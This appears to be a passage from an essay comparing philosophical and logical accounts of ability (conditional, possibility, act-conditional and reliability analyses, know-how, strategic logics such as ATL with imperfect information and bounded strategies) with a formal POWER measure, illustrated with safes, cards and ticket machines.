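People can also have an ability without passing the test. A good golfer who misses an easy putt has tried and failed, so it is false that she would have made it if she had tried, but we still think she was able to make it. Mandelkern and colleagues add the case of a healthy man who can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but not if he tries, because concentrating on his breathing disturbs it.

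Their most unusual case concerns what people cannot avoid doing. The wires of an elevator's two buttons are crossed, so "1" leads to the basement and "B" to the first floor. John doesn't know this and will press one of them. If he tried to avoid the first floor, he would press "B" and end up there, so the conditional analysis implies that he is unable to avoid the first floor. By the same reasoning, he is unable to avoid the basement, but the two conclusions cannot both be true. John is free to go to either floor, but he would press the wrong button because of his mistaken belief. With uniform rewards for the two floors, his suboptimal POWER is 1/3 and his POWER is 2/3.

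### Ability as a kind of possibility

According to possibility accounts, a person can do something if they do it in at least one possible world that meets a certain condition. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone. David Lewis argued in 1976 that context supplies the condition, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed this into a general theory of words such as "can" and "must".

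Whether Jane can ride her stolen bicycle depends on which facts we hold fixed. She can if we hold fixed only her strength and training, but not if we also hold fixed that the bicycle is gone. Similarly, "John can speak Greek" may mean that he is fluent, or only that he could learn it, unlike an ape.

The theory explains how the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another, but it is less convincing as an account of what an ability is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems odd that whether Jane has an ability should depend on the interests of the people talking about her.

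POWER and reachability resemble a possibility account that holds fixed the agent's body and surroundings but not its knowledge or habits. In some possible world where the body and surroundings are the same, the person at the keypad enters the right code. The person can therefore open the safe under this account, as under the formal measures.

Mandelkern and colleagues object that possibility alone is not enough for ability. Susie, a small child who rarely hits the dartboard, offers to take her parent's turn and says she can hit the bullseye. Nothing about her body or the room rules this out, but we wouldn't accept her claim. Restricting the account to normal worlds doesn't solve the problem, because it would also exclude things Susie can do. She can recite an obscure sentence of philosophy if she wants to, although this would be at least as abnormal for a small child as hitting a bullseye.

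### Kenny's pack of cards

Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability does not follow the logic of possibility. If you have a face-down pack of cards and someone asks you for a card that is either red or black, you can pick one out. But you don't have the ability to pick out a red card on request, or a black one.

If ability is possibility, this combination cannot occur. The proof is short:

1. Suppose you are able to draw a card that is red or black.
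2. By the possibility account, there is an allowed world in which you draw such a card.
3. In that world, the card has a particular color. Suppose it is red.
4. There is then an allowed world in which you draw a red card, so you are able to draw a red card. If the card is black, you are able to draw a black one.

Kenny also describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. In many systems of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, whatever happens is possible, so the player would have had the ability to hit it. A defender can choose a weaker system without this principle, but that doesn't help with the cards, because the proof works even in the weakest standard system.

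Mark Brown's 1988 response keeps possible worlds but groups them into sets. On a simple version of this idea, you are able to do something if one of your choices leads to it in every world that the choice leaves open. Taking the top card leaves open some worlds where the card is red and others where it is black, so it guarantees a card that is red or black but doesn't guarantee either color.

Mandelkern and colleagues object that Brown's account gives the wrong meaning to claims that someone "cannot but" do something. If Ginger cannot but eat another cookie, she will eat one whatever she tries. On Brown's account, the claim would mean only that she might eat one whatever she chooses.

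They accept Kenny's inference for a single draw. Leo can draw red or he can draw black, but it is not settled which, so neither claim is clearly true. They reject the inference for Leo's general abilities, because he might be able to draw red on some occasions and black on others without generally being able to do either. This keeps the logic consistent, but it still sounds strange to say of a single draw that Leo can draw red or can draw black when nobody can say which.

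### An available act that would work

Mandelkern and colleagues' own proposal combines possibility with the conditional. They call it the act conditional analysis:

$$S\text{ can }\varphi\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\exists A\in\mathcal A_S:\; S\text{ does }\varphi\text{ in the closest world where }S\text{ tries to do }A$$

Here 𝒜_S is the set of actions practically available to the person S. Roughly, an action is available if S could reasonably decide on it as a way to bring about φ or to prevent it. The act A may differ from φ, so the man who can't breathe normally by trying to can breathe normally by working on a paper. The golfer whose ball a gust of wind blew off course was able to make the shot, because she would have made it by aiming a little to the right. The person with the phobia is unable to take the candy, because they couldn't reasonably decide to take it.

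On this analysis, what a person can do also depends on what she knows. Suppose one of 100 buttons wins a prize, and Lizzie has one press and doesn't know which button it is. Normally, an action is available only if the person knows that it leads to the result, so pressing button 7 is not an available way for her to win, even if it is the winning button. We would therefore hesitate to say that Lizzie can win. This is clearer when the stakes are higher. Suppose she is on a falling plane where one button turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If the crew asked who could turn on the autopilot and Lizzie said that she could, they would rightly blame her when they learned that she was guessing.

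However, one can also argue that Lizzie can win. She can press button 1, button 2 and so on up to button 100. One of these is the winning button, so she can press the winning button, and therefore she can win. Mandelkern and colleagues think this reasoning is valid and might make a listener take back the claim that she can't win. They say "Lizzie can't win" and "Lizzie can press button 7" both sound true because the set of available actions changes with the question. Pressing button 7 isn't available when we ask whether she can win, because she doesn't know that it wins, but it is available when we ask whether she can press button 7, because she needs no special knowledge to press it.

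Mandelkern and colleagues also distinguish two readings of "can". On the subjective reading, the actions available to Lizzie depend on what she knows. On the objective reading, they depend on all the facts of her situation, so a bystander who knows the wiring can say that she is able to win by pressing button 7.

The objective reading is still stricter than possibility. In another of their examples, Susie and an expert named Smith unknowingly play with darts that are heavier than usual. It is possible for either of them to hit the bullseye, but only Smith is able to in the objective sense. He would hit it if he compensated for the weight, while no instruction would make Susie's throw accurate.

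The objective reading therefore gives the agent full information but leaves its skill as it is, whereas POWER idealizes both. The safe example shows the difference if we replace "would succeed" with a probability of success. The table gives this probability for four people, each with one attempt. A person with unsteady hands hits a wrong key one time in ten.

| Person at the keypad | Best possible policy | Best act, with the person's own hands | What happens when they try |
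|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hands, knows the code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady hands, doesn't know the code | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Unsteady hands, knows the code | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Unsteady hands, doesn't know the code | 1 | 0.73 | 0.001 |

The last two columns show separately how much the person loses through lack of skill and lack of knowledge. Suboptimal POWER combines the two.

The weak point of the analysis is the idea of an available action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that availability is already a kind of ability, so the analysis explains ability partly in terms of itself. Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to clarify the notion, not reduce it to something else. Availability also changes with a person's plans. Someone who has decided to see a movie can truthfully say he isn't able to come to dinner, although he would get there if he tried. This fits how people talk,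 but a measure of power would be of little use if a person's power fell whenever they made a decision.

### Reliable success

On Jaster's account, as simplified by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is able to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. A good golfer who misses one easy putt is still able to sink easy putts, because she sinks most of them, while a single bullseye by a hopeless darts player counts for little. The account also explains how one person can be better at something than another, since one can succeed in a higher proportion of those situations.

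It also gives the result Kenny wanted if the required proportion is above 1/2. Someone who intends to draw a card that is red or black always succeeds, while someone who intends to draw a red one succeeds half the time. A lower threshold, such as 0.4, implies that you can draw a red card from a face-down pack. You would still be unable to draw a heart, or to draw a diamond, because each intention would succeed only 1/4 of the time.

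In Lehrer's case, the man with an aversion to red candy may succeed in every situation in which he intends to take it. Jaster therefore adds the requirement that the person have the intention in some relevant situations. Whether he can take the candy then depends on whether the relevant situations include those in which he has overcome the aversion. Jaster also has to say what a proportion means when there are infinitely many possible situations. POWER avoids this problem for goals by starting from a probability distribution over them, but someone has to choose the distribution.

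How high the proportion must be depends on context. Mandelkern and colleagues say that Stephen Curry, a basketball player, can make a difficult three-point shot even if he makes such shots only about half the time. Someone who draws a card from a face-down pack also gets a red one half the time, but we don't say that they can draw a red card. So the success rate alone doesn't explain our judgment.

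What differs is how much the intention matters. Curry could miss whenever he wanted to, whereas the person with the cards would draw red half the time even if they wanted black. Suboptimal POWER reflects this because it averages over goals. Suppose there are two permanent outcomes in each case, with uniform rewards. Curry gets his preferred outcome half the time if he wants to score and always if he wants to miss, so his score is

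$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{7}{12}\approx 0.58$$

The person with the cards scores 1/2, the same as someone with no choice. So a success rate for a single goal cannot replace a measure that covers what the agent could do with other goals.

The philosopher Alfred Mele makes a related distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolled a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, because they did, but not the intentional ability, which requires control.

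One situation can offer more possible outcomes than another but fewer that you can reliably bring about. Suppose you may take one card, either from a face-down pack of 52 or from two face-up cards. Each card leads to a different permanent outcome, and rewards are uniform.

| | Face-down pack | Two face-up cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cards you could possibly take | 52 | 2 |
| POWER | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Chance of getting the card you want | 1/52 | 1 |
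| Suboptimal POWER | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The third row shows the chance of getting a card you want from that pack or pair. The pack ranks higher on the possibility account because it offers more cards, while the two cards rank higher on the success account because you can choose between them.

### Ability in general and ability here and now

A trained tennis player with a racket and a ball, standing at the service line, has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from a court and has no racket, she has only the general ability. Philosophers disagree about which kind is more basic. A specific ability might be a general ability plus an opportunity, or a general ability might consist of specific abilities in a range of circumstances.

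Reachability and suboptimal POWER both describe a particular state, so they concern specific ability. Locking a tennis player in a room lowers her score for serving, even though she still knows how to serve. A success rate over many tasks is closer to a general ability. A locksmith who opens 90% of the locks she meets has a high general ability, but her chance of opening the next one might be 0 if she doesn't have her tools. We need to know an agent's specific abilities to judge whether it is dangerous in its present position, but we also need to know its general abilities to predict what would happen if someone gave it tools or moved it elsewhere.

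A person can use some general abilities only in a narrow range of circumstances. Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, asks which kinds of ability give a person the control that free will seems to require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittle also separates global abilities, which a person can use in a wide range of circumstances, from local ones. A player who can serve only on a perfect court without wind still has the general ability to serve when she is at home, but that ability is local.

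The distinction also affects accounts that treat abilities as dispositions, like fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if someone hits it. Likewise, a person could keep an ability while something prevents its use. Randolph Clarke objects that if an obstacle would stop a person and they have no say over it, using the ability isn't up to them. His objection is convincing for specific ability, but it doesn't show that the person lacks the general ability.

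### Power in social theory

Political theorists have asked the same question about people's power over one another and over what happens in society. In *Toward a theory of social power*, Goldman (1972) wanted a precise framework for questions such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country and how power relates to freedom. Abizadeh lists Goldman among the writers who hold that power must operate through actions.

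A theory of this kind has to deal with people who don't know which of their actions would work. Suppose a woman inherits 51% of the votes in a company, but the notice informing her gets lost. She could replace the whole board by casting a vote. But if she wanted a new board, she would probably write a letter of complaint, which the board would ignore. Whether she has power over the company depends on whether we consider the vote she could cast or the letter she would probably write.

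Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, revised in 2002), distinguishes ability, which is what a person could do under suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what they can do in the conditions they actually face. This is close to the distinction between general and specific ability. Morriss also considers how a lack of knowledge limits what people can do. The heir has the votes, and nothing in her surroundings would stop her from using them, but she lacks a piece of knowledge. Testing her surroundings or her physical capacities would not reveal this.

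Morriss also warns against the vehicle fallacy, which identifies power with the resources that a person uses to exercise it. On his view, the heir's shares are a vehicle of power and not the power itself. The political scientist Keith Dowding replies that measuring power by resources need not be a fallacy if we measure them in the right way. The dispute matters in practice because shares and votes are much easier to count than abilities.

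The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen, applies similar ideas to well-being. In *The Capability Approach*, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) define capabilities as what people can do and be if they so choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or traveling. Functionings are the capabilities that people have realized. A person who fasts and a person who cannot afford food may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts has the capability to be well nourished. Dowding argues that capabilities reduce to the power of individuals.

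The phrase "if they so choose" resembles the conditional analysis and has the same problem with ignorance. Suppose a government offers a heating grant that a poor family has never heard of. If the family chose to apply, it would have a warm home. But if it chose to have a warm home, it would not know how to get one. A study that counts everyone eligible for the grant would overestimate what the policy gives people.

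### Reasons to include the agent's limits

We hold people responsible for what they could have done, which is one reason to make power depend on the agent. Suppose a child is trapped in a vault, and two bystanders each have one attempt at the code. One knows the code but walks away, while the other guesses and fails. We blame only the person who knew the code, and we can't explain why with a measure that gives both bystanders the same power to free the child.

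Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. A guard whose job includes learning the code is to blame for not knowing it. In such cases, responsibility depends partly on what the agent could have learned, which a measure of what the agent knows now leaves out.

Responsibility may not require the ability to act differently. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for a choice even if someone would have altered their brain to stop them choosing otherwise. Some philosophers reply that the person still had the general ability to choose otherwise, while others think only specific ability matters. The argument from responsibility therefore supports an agent-relative measure only if responsibility depends on ability.

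Freedom provides a less direct argument. Suppose a guard forgets to lock a prisoner's cell, and the prisoner never tries the door. If freedom is the absence of obstacles, he was free to leave all along. But if freedom means that he would leave if he chose to, he was free only if choosing to leave would have led him to try the door. A prisoner who would have spent the night digging a tunnel instead was not free in this second sense, even though the door was unlocked.

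The argument from prediction doesn't depend on any theory of freedom or blame. If 1,000 strangers each make one guess at the safe, about one of them will open it. Concluding that all 1,000 can open it doesn't help someone who wants to know how safe the contents are. That person needs to know how likely people are to try and what happens when they do.

### Reasons to leave them out

Some kinds of power seem to belong to a position, whoever occupies it. The shareholder's 51% would allow any owner to replace the board, and a president has the right to veto a law from the first day in office, even without having read the constitution. An idealized measure suits people who design institutions, because they need to know what the most capable occupant of a position could do with it, and the present occupant's ignorance won't last.

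We can accept this and still say that the office may carry great power while its present holder can use little of it, just as a piano makes many pieces possible but doesn't let a beginner play them. We then need both measures, and reporting the office's power as the person's would be misleading.

Another objection is that ignorance is easy to cure. Lizzie is one word away from winning the prize, and a stranger could open the safe after hearing three digits. It seems strange to say that a whisper could raise someone's power from almost nothing to complete control. By comparison, Susie would need years of practice to hit the bullseye reliably.

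This objection is persuasive when the information is freely available. But some ignorance is hard to cure, such as not knowing the prime factors of a very large number, and some persists because other people want it to. The owner of a safe relies on strangers not knowing the code. If we ignored their ignorance because someone could tell them the code, we would have to say that the lock protects nothing. It is better to ask how hard it would be for the agent to find out and who could prevent it.

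The difficulty of comparing people is harder to resolve. If each person's score depends on their own knowledge and habits, a difference between two people's scores may come from their circumstances or from the people themselves. Suppose we want to know whether the face-down pack or the two face-up cards gives people more power. Someone who has secretly marked the pack and recognizes every card scores 0.98 with the pack and 0.67 with the two cards. Everyone else scores 0.50 with the pack and 0.67 with the two cards. The pack therefore has the higher average score only if more than about 35% of the people can read the marks.

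We could make the scores comparable again by evaluating every situation for one standard person, but then they would no longer describe anyone who differs from the standard. If the standard person can climb stairs, a building without an elevator gets a good score even though some people cannot reach its upper floors. If the standard person reads English, a building whose exit signs are all in English also gets a good score. An optimal agent is a standard of this kind too, because it finds every exit whatever language the signs are in.

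## Knowing how, and strategies an agent can recognize

The heir could learn from one sentence that she holds 51% of the votes, but a beginner can't learn to play the piano that way. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing a fact and knowing how to do something are two kinds of knowledge. Logicians have asked a related question about what an agent must know before we can say that it has a strategy, and not only that one exists.

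### Know-how as ability or as knowledge of facts

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, readers often take him to mean that know-how is simply an ability, or a set of dispositions to act skillfully. Ryle pointed out that no list of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. He also argued that the opposite view leads to a regress. If we had to consider a relevant fact before we could act intelligently, we would have to consider another fact before we could consider the first one intelligently, and we could never begin. Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that people use facts without considering them. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because they know that this opens the door, without having to think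 about it.

Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue in *Knowing How* that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, you know how to swim if you know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. Similarly, you know where to find an Italian newspaper if you know, of some place, that you can find one there. Their argument relies partly on how English speakers talk about knowledge, and critics think it gives this evidence too much weight. Noë (2005) claims in *Against intellectualism* that the argument gives us no reason to take the view seriously.

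A harder objection concerns a novice whose instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully says, "You could swim that way too." The novice now knows the required fact but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson answer that she must also think of that way of swimming in a practical form, one that can guide her own movements. Some critics find this answer obscure, or suspect that it assumes the know-how it is meant to explain. Carlotta Pavese compares the practical form to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the machine can already execute.

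How quickly a person's power can change depends on which side of this dispute is right. If all know-how were like knowing a code, a note could give a beginner a pianist's abilities. On Pavese's version, the beginner first has to acquire the basic steps through practice, so this kind of factual knowledge would take almost as long to gain as a skill.

A pianist who loses her arms in an accident seems to still know how to play, even though she can't. Stanley and Williamson hold that know-how does not require ability. Their opponents reply that she keeps the general ability to play and has lost only the specific one. On either account, her power to produce a sonata at the piano has fallen to zero, so knowing how to do something is not enough to give an agent the power to do it.

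| Person at the piano | Knows how to play the sonata | Some policy plays it | Plays it when they try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pianist | yes | yes | yes |
| Pianist who has lost her arms | yes | no | no |
| Beginner with nimble fingers | no | yes | no |

POWER depends on the third column and suboptimal POWER on the fourth. Neither distinguishes the injured pianist from someone who has lost their arms and never learned to play. But a robotic hand that carried out instructions note by note would restore much of the pianist's power and do little for the other person.

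People can also succeed without knowing how. In an example by Katherine Hawley, a woman smokes to annoy a man named Joe. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but she unconsciously taps the cigarette pack whenever she smokes, and he hates the tapping. She annoys him every time she tries, so her suboptimal POWER for this goal is as high as possible. If she switched to a soft pouch, she would lose the ability and not know why.

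### Knowing that some code works and knowing which

The AI researcher Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, objected that AI planning systems treated an agent as able to achieve a goal whenever it could physically perform an action that would achieve it. For example, anyone with normal abilities can physically dial the right combination of a safe, but it would be misleading to say they can therefore open it.

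If K means "the agent knows that", we can write the difference as

$$K\,\exists c\;\text{Opens}(c)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\exists c\;K\,\text{Opens}(c)$$

The left formula means that the agent knows that some code opens the safe. The right one means that there is a particular code that the agent knows will open it. The formulas differ only in the order of their symbols. Moore illustrates the same difference with a man named Ralph, who knows that there are spies but doesn't know of any particular person that they are a spy.

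In Moore's possible-worlds definition, an agent knows something if it is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. For a stranger at the keypad there are 1,000 such worlds, one for each code. The left formula is true because some code works in each world, and the right one is false because no single code works in all of them. Learning the first digit reduces the number of worlds to 100, but the right formula becomes true only when one code is left.

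Under Moore's definition, an agent can achieve a goal by an action if it knows which action it is and that it would achieve the goal. Unlike "dial 417", "dial the combination" describes a different action in each of the 1,000 worlds, so the stranger doesn't know which action it is. For a plan with several steps, the agent only has to know what to do now and that it will be able to finish afterward. A stranger who knows that the code is on a note in the drawer can therefore open the safe, as an ideal learner can.

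The definition assumes that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so a code taken from the billionth prime is no harder for Moore's agent than for an ideal learner. Moore treats the assumption as a default to drop when there is evidence against it.

### Strategies that work and strategies the agent can use

Computer scientists need a similar distinction when they check systems in which several agents act over time. A standard language for this is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p means that the group A has a strategy that eventually makes p true, whatever the other agents do.

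ATL is stricter than POWER in games because it requires a strategy that works whatever the other players do. Two weak chess players can both have the POWER to win, but in ATL at most one of them can have a strategy that wins against every reply.

In its basic form, however, ATL lets a strategy depend on facts that the agent cannot observe. Suppose a safe has two unlabelled buttons, and the agent has one press. In state 1, the left button opens the safe and the right button bolts it permanently. In state 2, the buttons are the other way round. The agent cannot tell the states apart. A strategy assigns a button to each state, so there are four:

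| Button in state 1 | Button in state 2 | Result in state 1 | Result in state 2 | Same action in both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | opens | bolts | yes |
| Right | Right | bolts | opens | yes |
| Left | Right | opens | opens | no |
| Right | Left | bolts | bolts | no |

Basic ATL counts the agent as able to open the safe in both states, because the strategy in the third row always works. But to follow that strategy, the agent would have to know which state it is in. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) defines a uniform strategy as one that prescribes the same action in all states the agent cannot distinguish. Pierre-Yves Schobbens (2004) and Wojciech Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes (2007) helped develop the theory of ability for agents that cannot always tell which state they are in.

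Whether the agent can open the safe with a uniform strategy depends on which states the strategy must work from. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) uses both an objective and a subjective version of ability. In the objective version, the strategy only has to work from the actual state. Always pressing left works in state 1 and always pressing right works in state 2, so the agent is able to open the safe in either state. It also knows that it is able to, because this is true in both states it considers possible. In the subjective version, one uniform strategy must work from every state the agent considers possible, and neither of these two strategies does. The agent therefore knows that some code works, but the subjective version requires it to know which one.

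An agent can gain the missing strategy by learning about other people's actions. Naumov and Yuan (2021), in *Intelligence in strategic games*, study strategies that depend on intelligence about opponents' actions. If a guard chooses the wiring and an informant reports the choice, the agent can tell the two states apart, and the strategy in the third row becomes uniform.

### Limits on memory

Suppose the wrong button now does nothing and the agent may press as often as it likes. An agent with no memory presses the same button forever, so in one of the two states the safe never opens. An agent that remembers its last press can press left and then right, which opens the safe in both states.

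Memory makes this difference only because the agent can't see the wiring. With perfect information, memory adds nothing in ATL, as *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) notes, and it adds nothing to POWER either. Ågotnes and Walther's *A Logic of Strategic Ability Under Bounded Memory* (2009) covers agents with limited memory.

With 1,000 codes and unlimited attempts, an agent whose memory has m possible contents can try at most m different codes, because its observations stay the same until the safe opens. It can therefore guarantee success only if m is at least 1,000, which takes about 10 bits of memory. If m is 999, the agent counts as unable to open the safe, although it would succeed with 999 of the 1,000 possible codes.

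### Strategies simple enough to follow

A strategy may also be too complicated for a person to follow. In *Natural Strategic Ability* (2019), Jamroga, Malvone and Murano therefore count only strategies up to a given complexity. They represent a strategy as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last rule applies when no other does. The complexity of the strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k F p means that A has a strategy of complexity at most k that eventually makes p true.

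Their main example is a badly programmed ticket machine. A customer must select a ticket and then pay. Paying too early or canceling after payment leads to an error. Listing the right action for each of the model's 11 states would be a valid strategy in ATL, but no ordinary customer would memorize it. A shorter strategy has five rules:

1. If you have paid, do nothing.
2. If you have a ticket, do nothing.
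3. If there is an error, do nothing.
4. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
5. Otherwise, select a ticket.

Each condition is one symbol long, so the strategy's complexity is 5. Jamroga and colleagues report that no simpler strategy guarantees a ticket. The customer is therefore able to buy a ticket with a bound of 5 but not with a bound of 4.

The conditions can mention only the labels the model attaches to states. In another example, adapted from Schobbens, a robber enters a bank while the bank sets its code to 0 or 1. Both resulting states have only the label "inside". "Always try 0" works in one state and "always try 1" in the other, each with complexity 1, but no list of rules of any length works from the start. Two states with the same label therefore restrict the robber just as two indistinguishable states do.

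Rules that refer to the past can help in such cases. In a simplified game of robot soccer, an attacker must lob the ball if the goalkeeper moved forward one step earlier and shoot if the goalkeeper stayed back. The labels of the present state don't record what the goalkeeper did, so no list of rules about the present works, however complex the list is allowed to be. A strategy of complexity 11 works if its rules can refer to the past.

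There is some evidence that this measure of complexity suits people. Jamroga and colleagues cite experiments in which the difficulty of a concept was often proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula for it. They also suggest measuring a voting system's resistance to vote buying by the complexity of the simplest scheme that a voter and a buyer could use. A minimum complexity that is reassuring when the voters are people would be much too low for software that can follow thousands of rules.

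Jamroga and colleagues make clear that complexity measures how hard a strategy is to follow, not how hard it is to find. If the model contains one safe whose code is 417, "in every case, enter 417" has a complexity of 1, so a stranger counts as able to open it even at the lowest bound. Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, instead limit computation using the asymptotic bounds of complexity theory, and show that different complexity classes lead to different abilities. Such bounds describe how computation grows with problem size, so they tell us about a series of safes with ever longer codes, but not about a single safe.

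### How hard the abilities are to check

Checking whether a formula is true in a model is called model checking, and its difficulty depends on which strategies count.

| Strategies that count | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|
| All, with perfect information | polynomial time |
| Uniform, without memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Uniform, with unlimited memory | undecidable |
| Natural, without memory, for a fixed bound | polynomial time |
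| Natural, without memory, for a variable bound and one claim about ability | NP-complete |
| Natural, without memory, for a variable bound and any formula | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |

NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time solution. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to problems in NP. A problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) cites the proofs of the results for uniform strategies. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) traces the undecidability to the problem of finding strategies for several agents with different information.

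An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a fixed complexity bound can still be slow. Conditions for the ticket machine are built from eight symbols: its four labels, "not", "and", "or" and an always-true symbol. With four actions to choose from, there are at most about 84 million rule lists of complexity 5 or less, and raising the bound by one multiplies this number by about 40. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies the search for a suitable strategy as the practical bottleneck.

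Uncertainty adds little computational complexity when strategies must be simple. In *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019) found that almost all of their complexity results for agents who can see everything also hold for agents who cannot.

### From a verdict to a score

These logics have two gaps as measures of power. A formula is either true or false, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that would succeed with 999 codes out of 1,000 from one that would succeed with a single code. Each formula also concerns only one goal, while power covers many. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to systems that involve chance, which addresses the first gap but not the second.

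POWER has the opposite strengths, since it averages over goals and gives a number. We can construct a combination by restricting its maximum to strategies that the agent could recognize and follow. This definition is a construction for illustration, not an established measure:

$$\text{POWER}_k(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\sigma\in U_k}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim b(s)}\big[V^{\sigma}_R(s',\gamma)-R(s')\big]\Big]$$

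Here U_k is the set of uniform strategies with a complexity of at most k, and b(s) gives the probability of each state that the agent cannot distinguish from s. The agent has to choose its strategy before it learns which of these states it is in. For the two unlabelled buttons, with uniform rewards and equal probabilities, the score is 1/2. If the agent knows the wiring, the score is 2/3, the same as ordinary POWER.

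Averaging over b(s) departs from the logics, which require a strategy to work in every state the agent considers possible. If we followed the logics and took the worst case instead, an agent that must settle on one button would score 1/3. That is below the 1/2 that a dead end scores, although pressing either button is just as good on average. The worst case is more useful to someone who needs a guarantee, such as the designer of a security system, than to someone who wants to know how much an agent will typically achieve.

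Raising the complexity bound k can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose a traveler can go to a bus stop with two labelled buses, or to a machine that sells tickets to three cities, and cannot leave a destination after reaching it. Boarding either bus takes a strategy of complexity 1, while buying any of the tickets takes one of complexity 5. A traveler limited to simpler strategies at the machine stays at the station for good. For a patient traveler with uniform rewards, the bus stop scores 2/3 at every bound. The machine scores 1/2 for bounds from 1 to 4 and 4/5 from 5 upward, because the traveler can then choose among three cities and the station. Ordinary POWER gives the machine 4/5 regardless of the bound.

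Like bounded optimality, the formula does not depend on whether anyone can find the best strategy, so a traveler who could follow the five rules but would never think of them also scores 4/5 at the machine. Only pol represents the strategy the traveler would choose.

The score also depends on the modeller's vocabulary. Suppose we label as "finished" every state of the ticket machine in which the customer has paid, has a ticket or has caused an error. Three rules are then enough: if finished, do nothing; if selected, pay; otherwise, select. The complexity falls from 5 to 3, so a customer with a bound of 4 becomes able to buy a ticket, even though the machine and the customer are unchanged.
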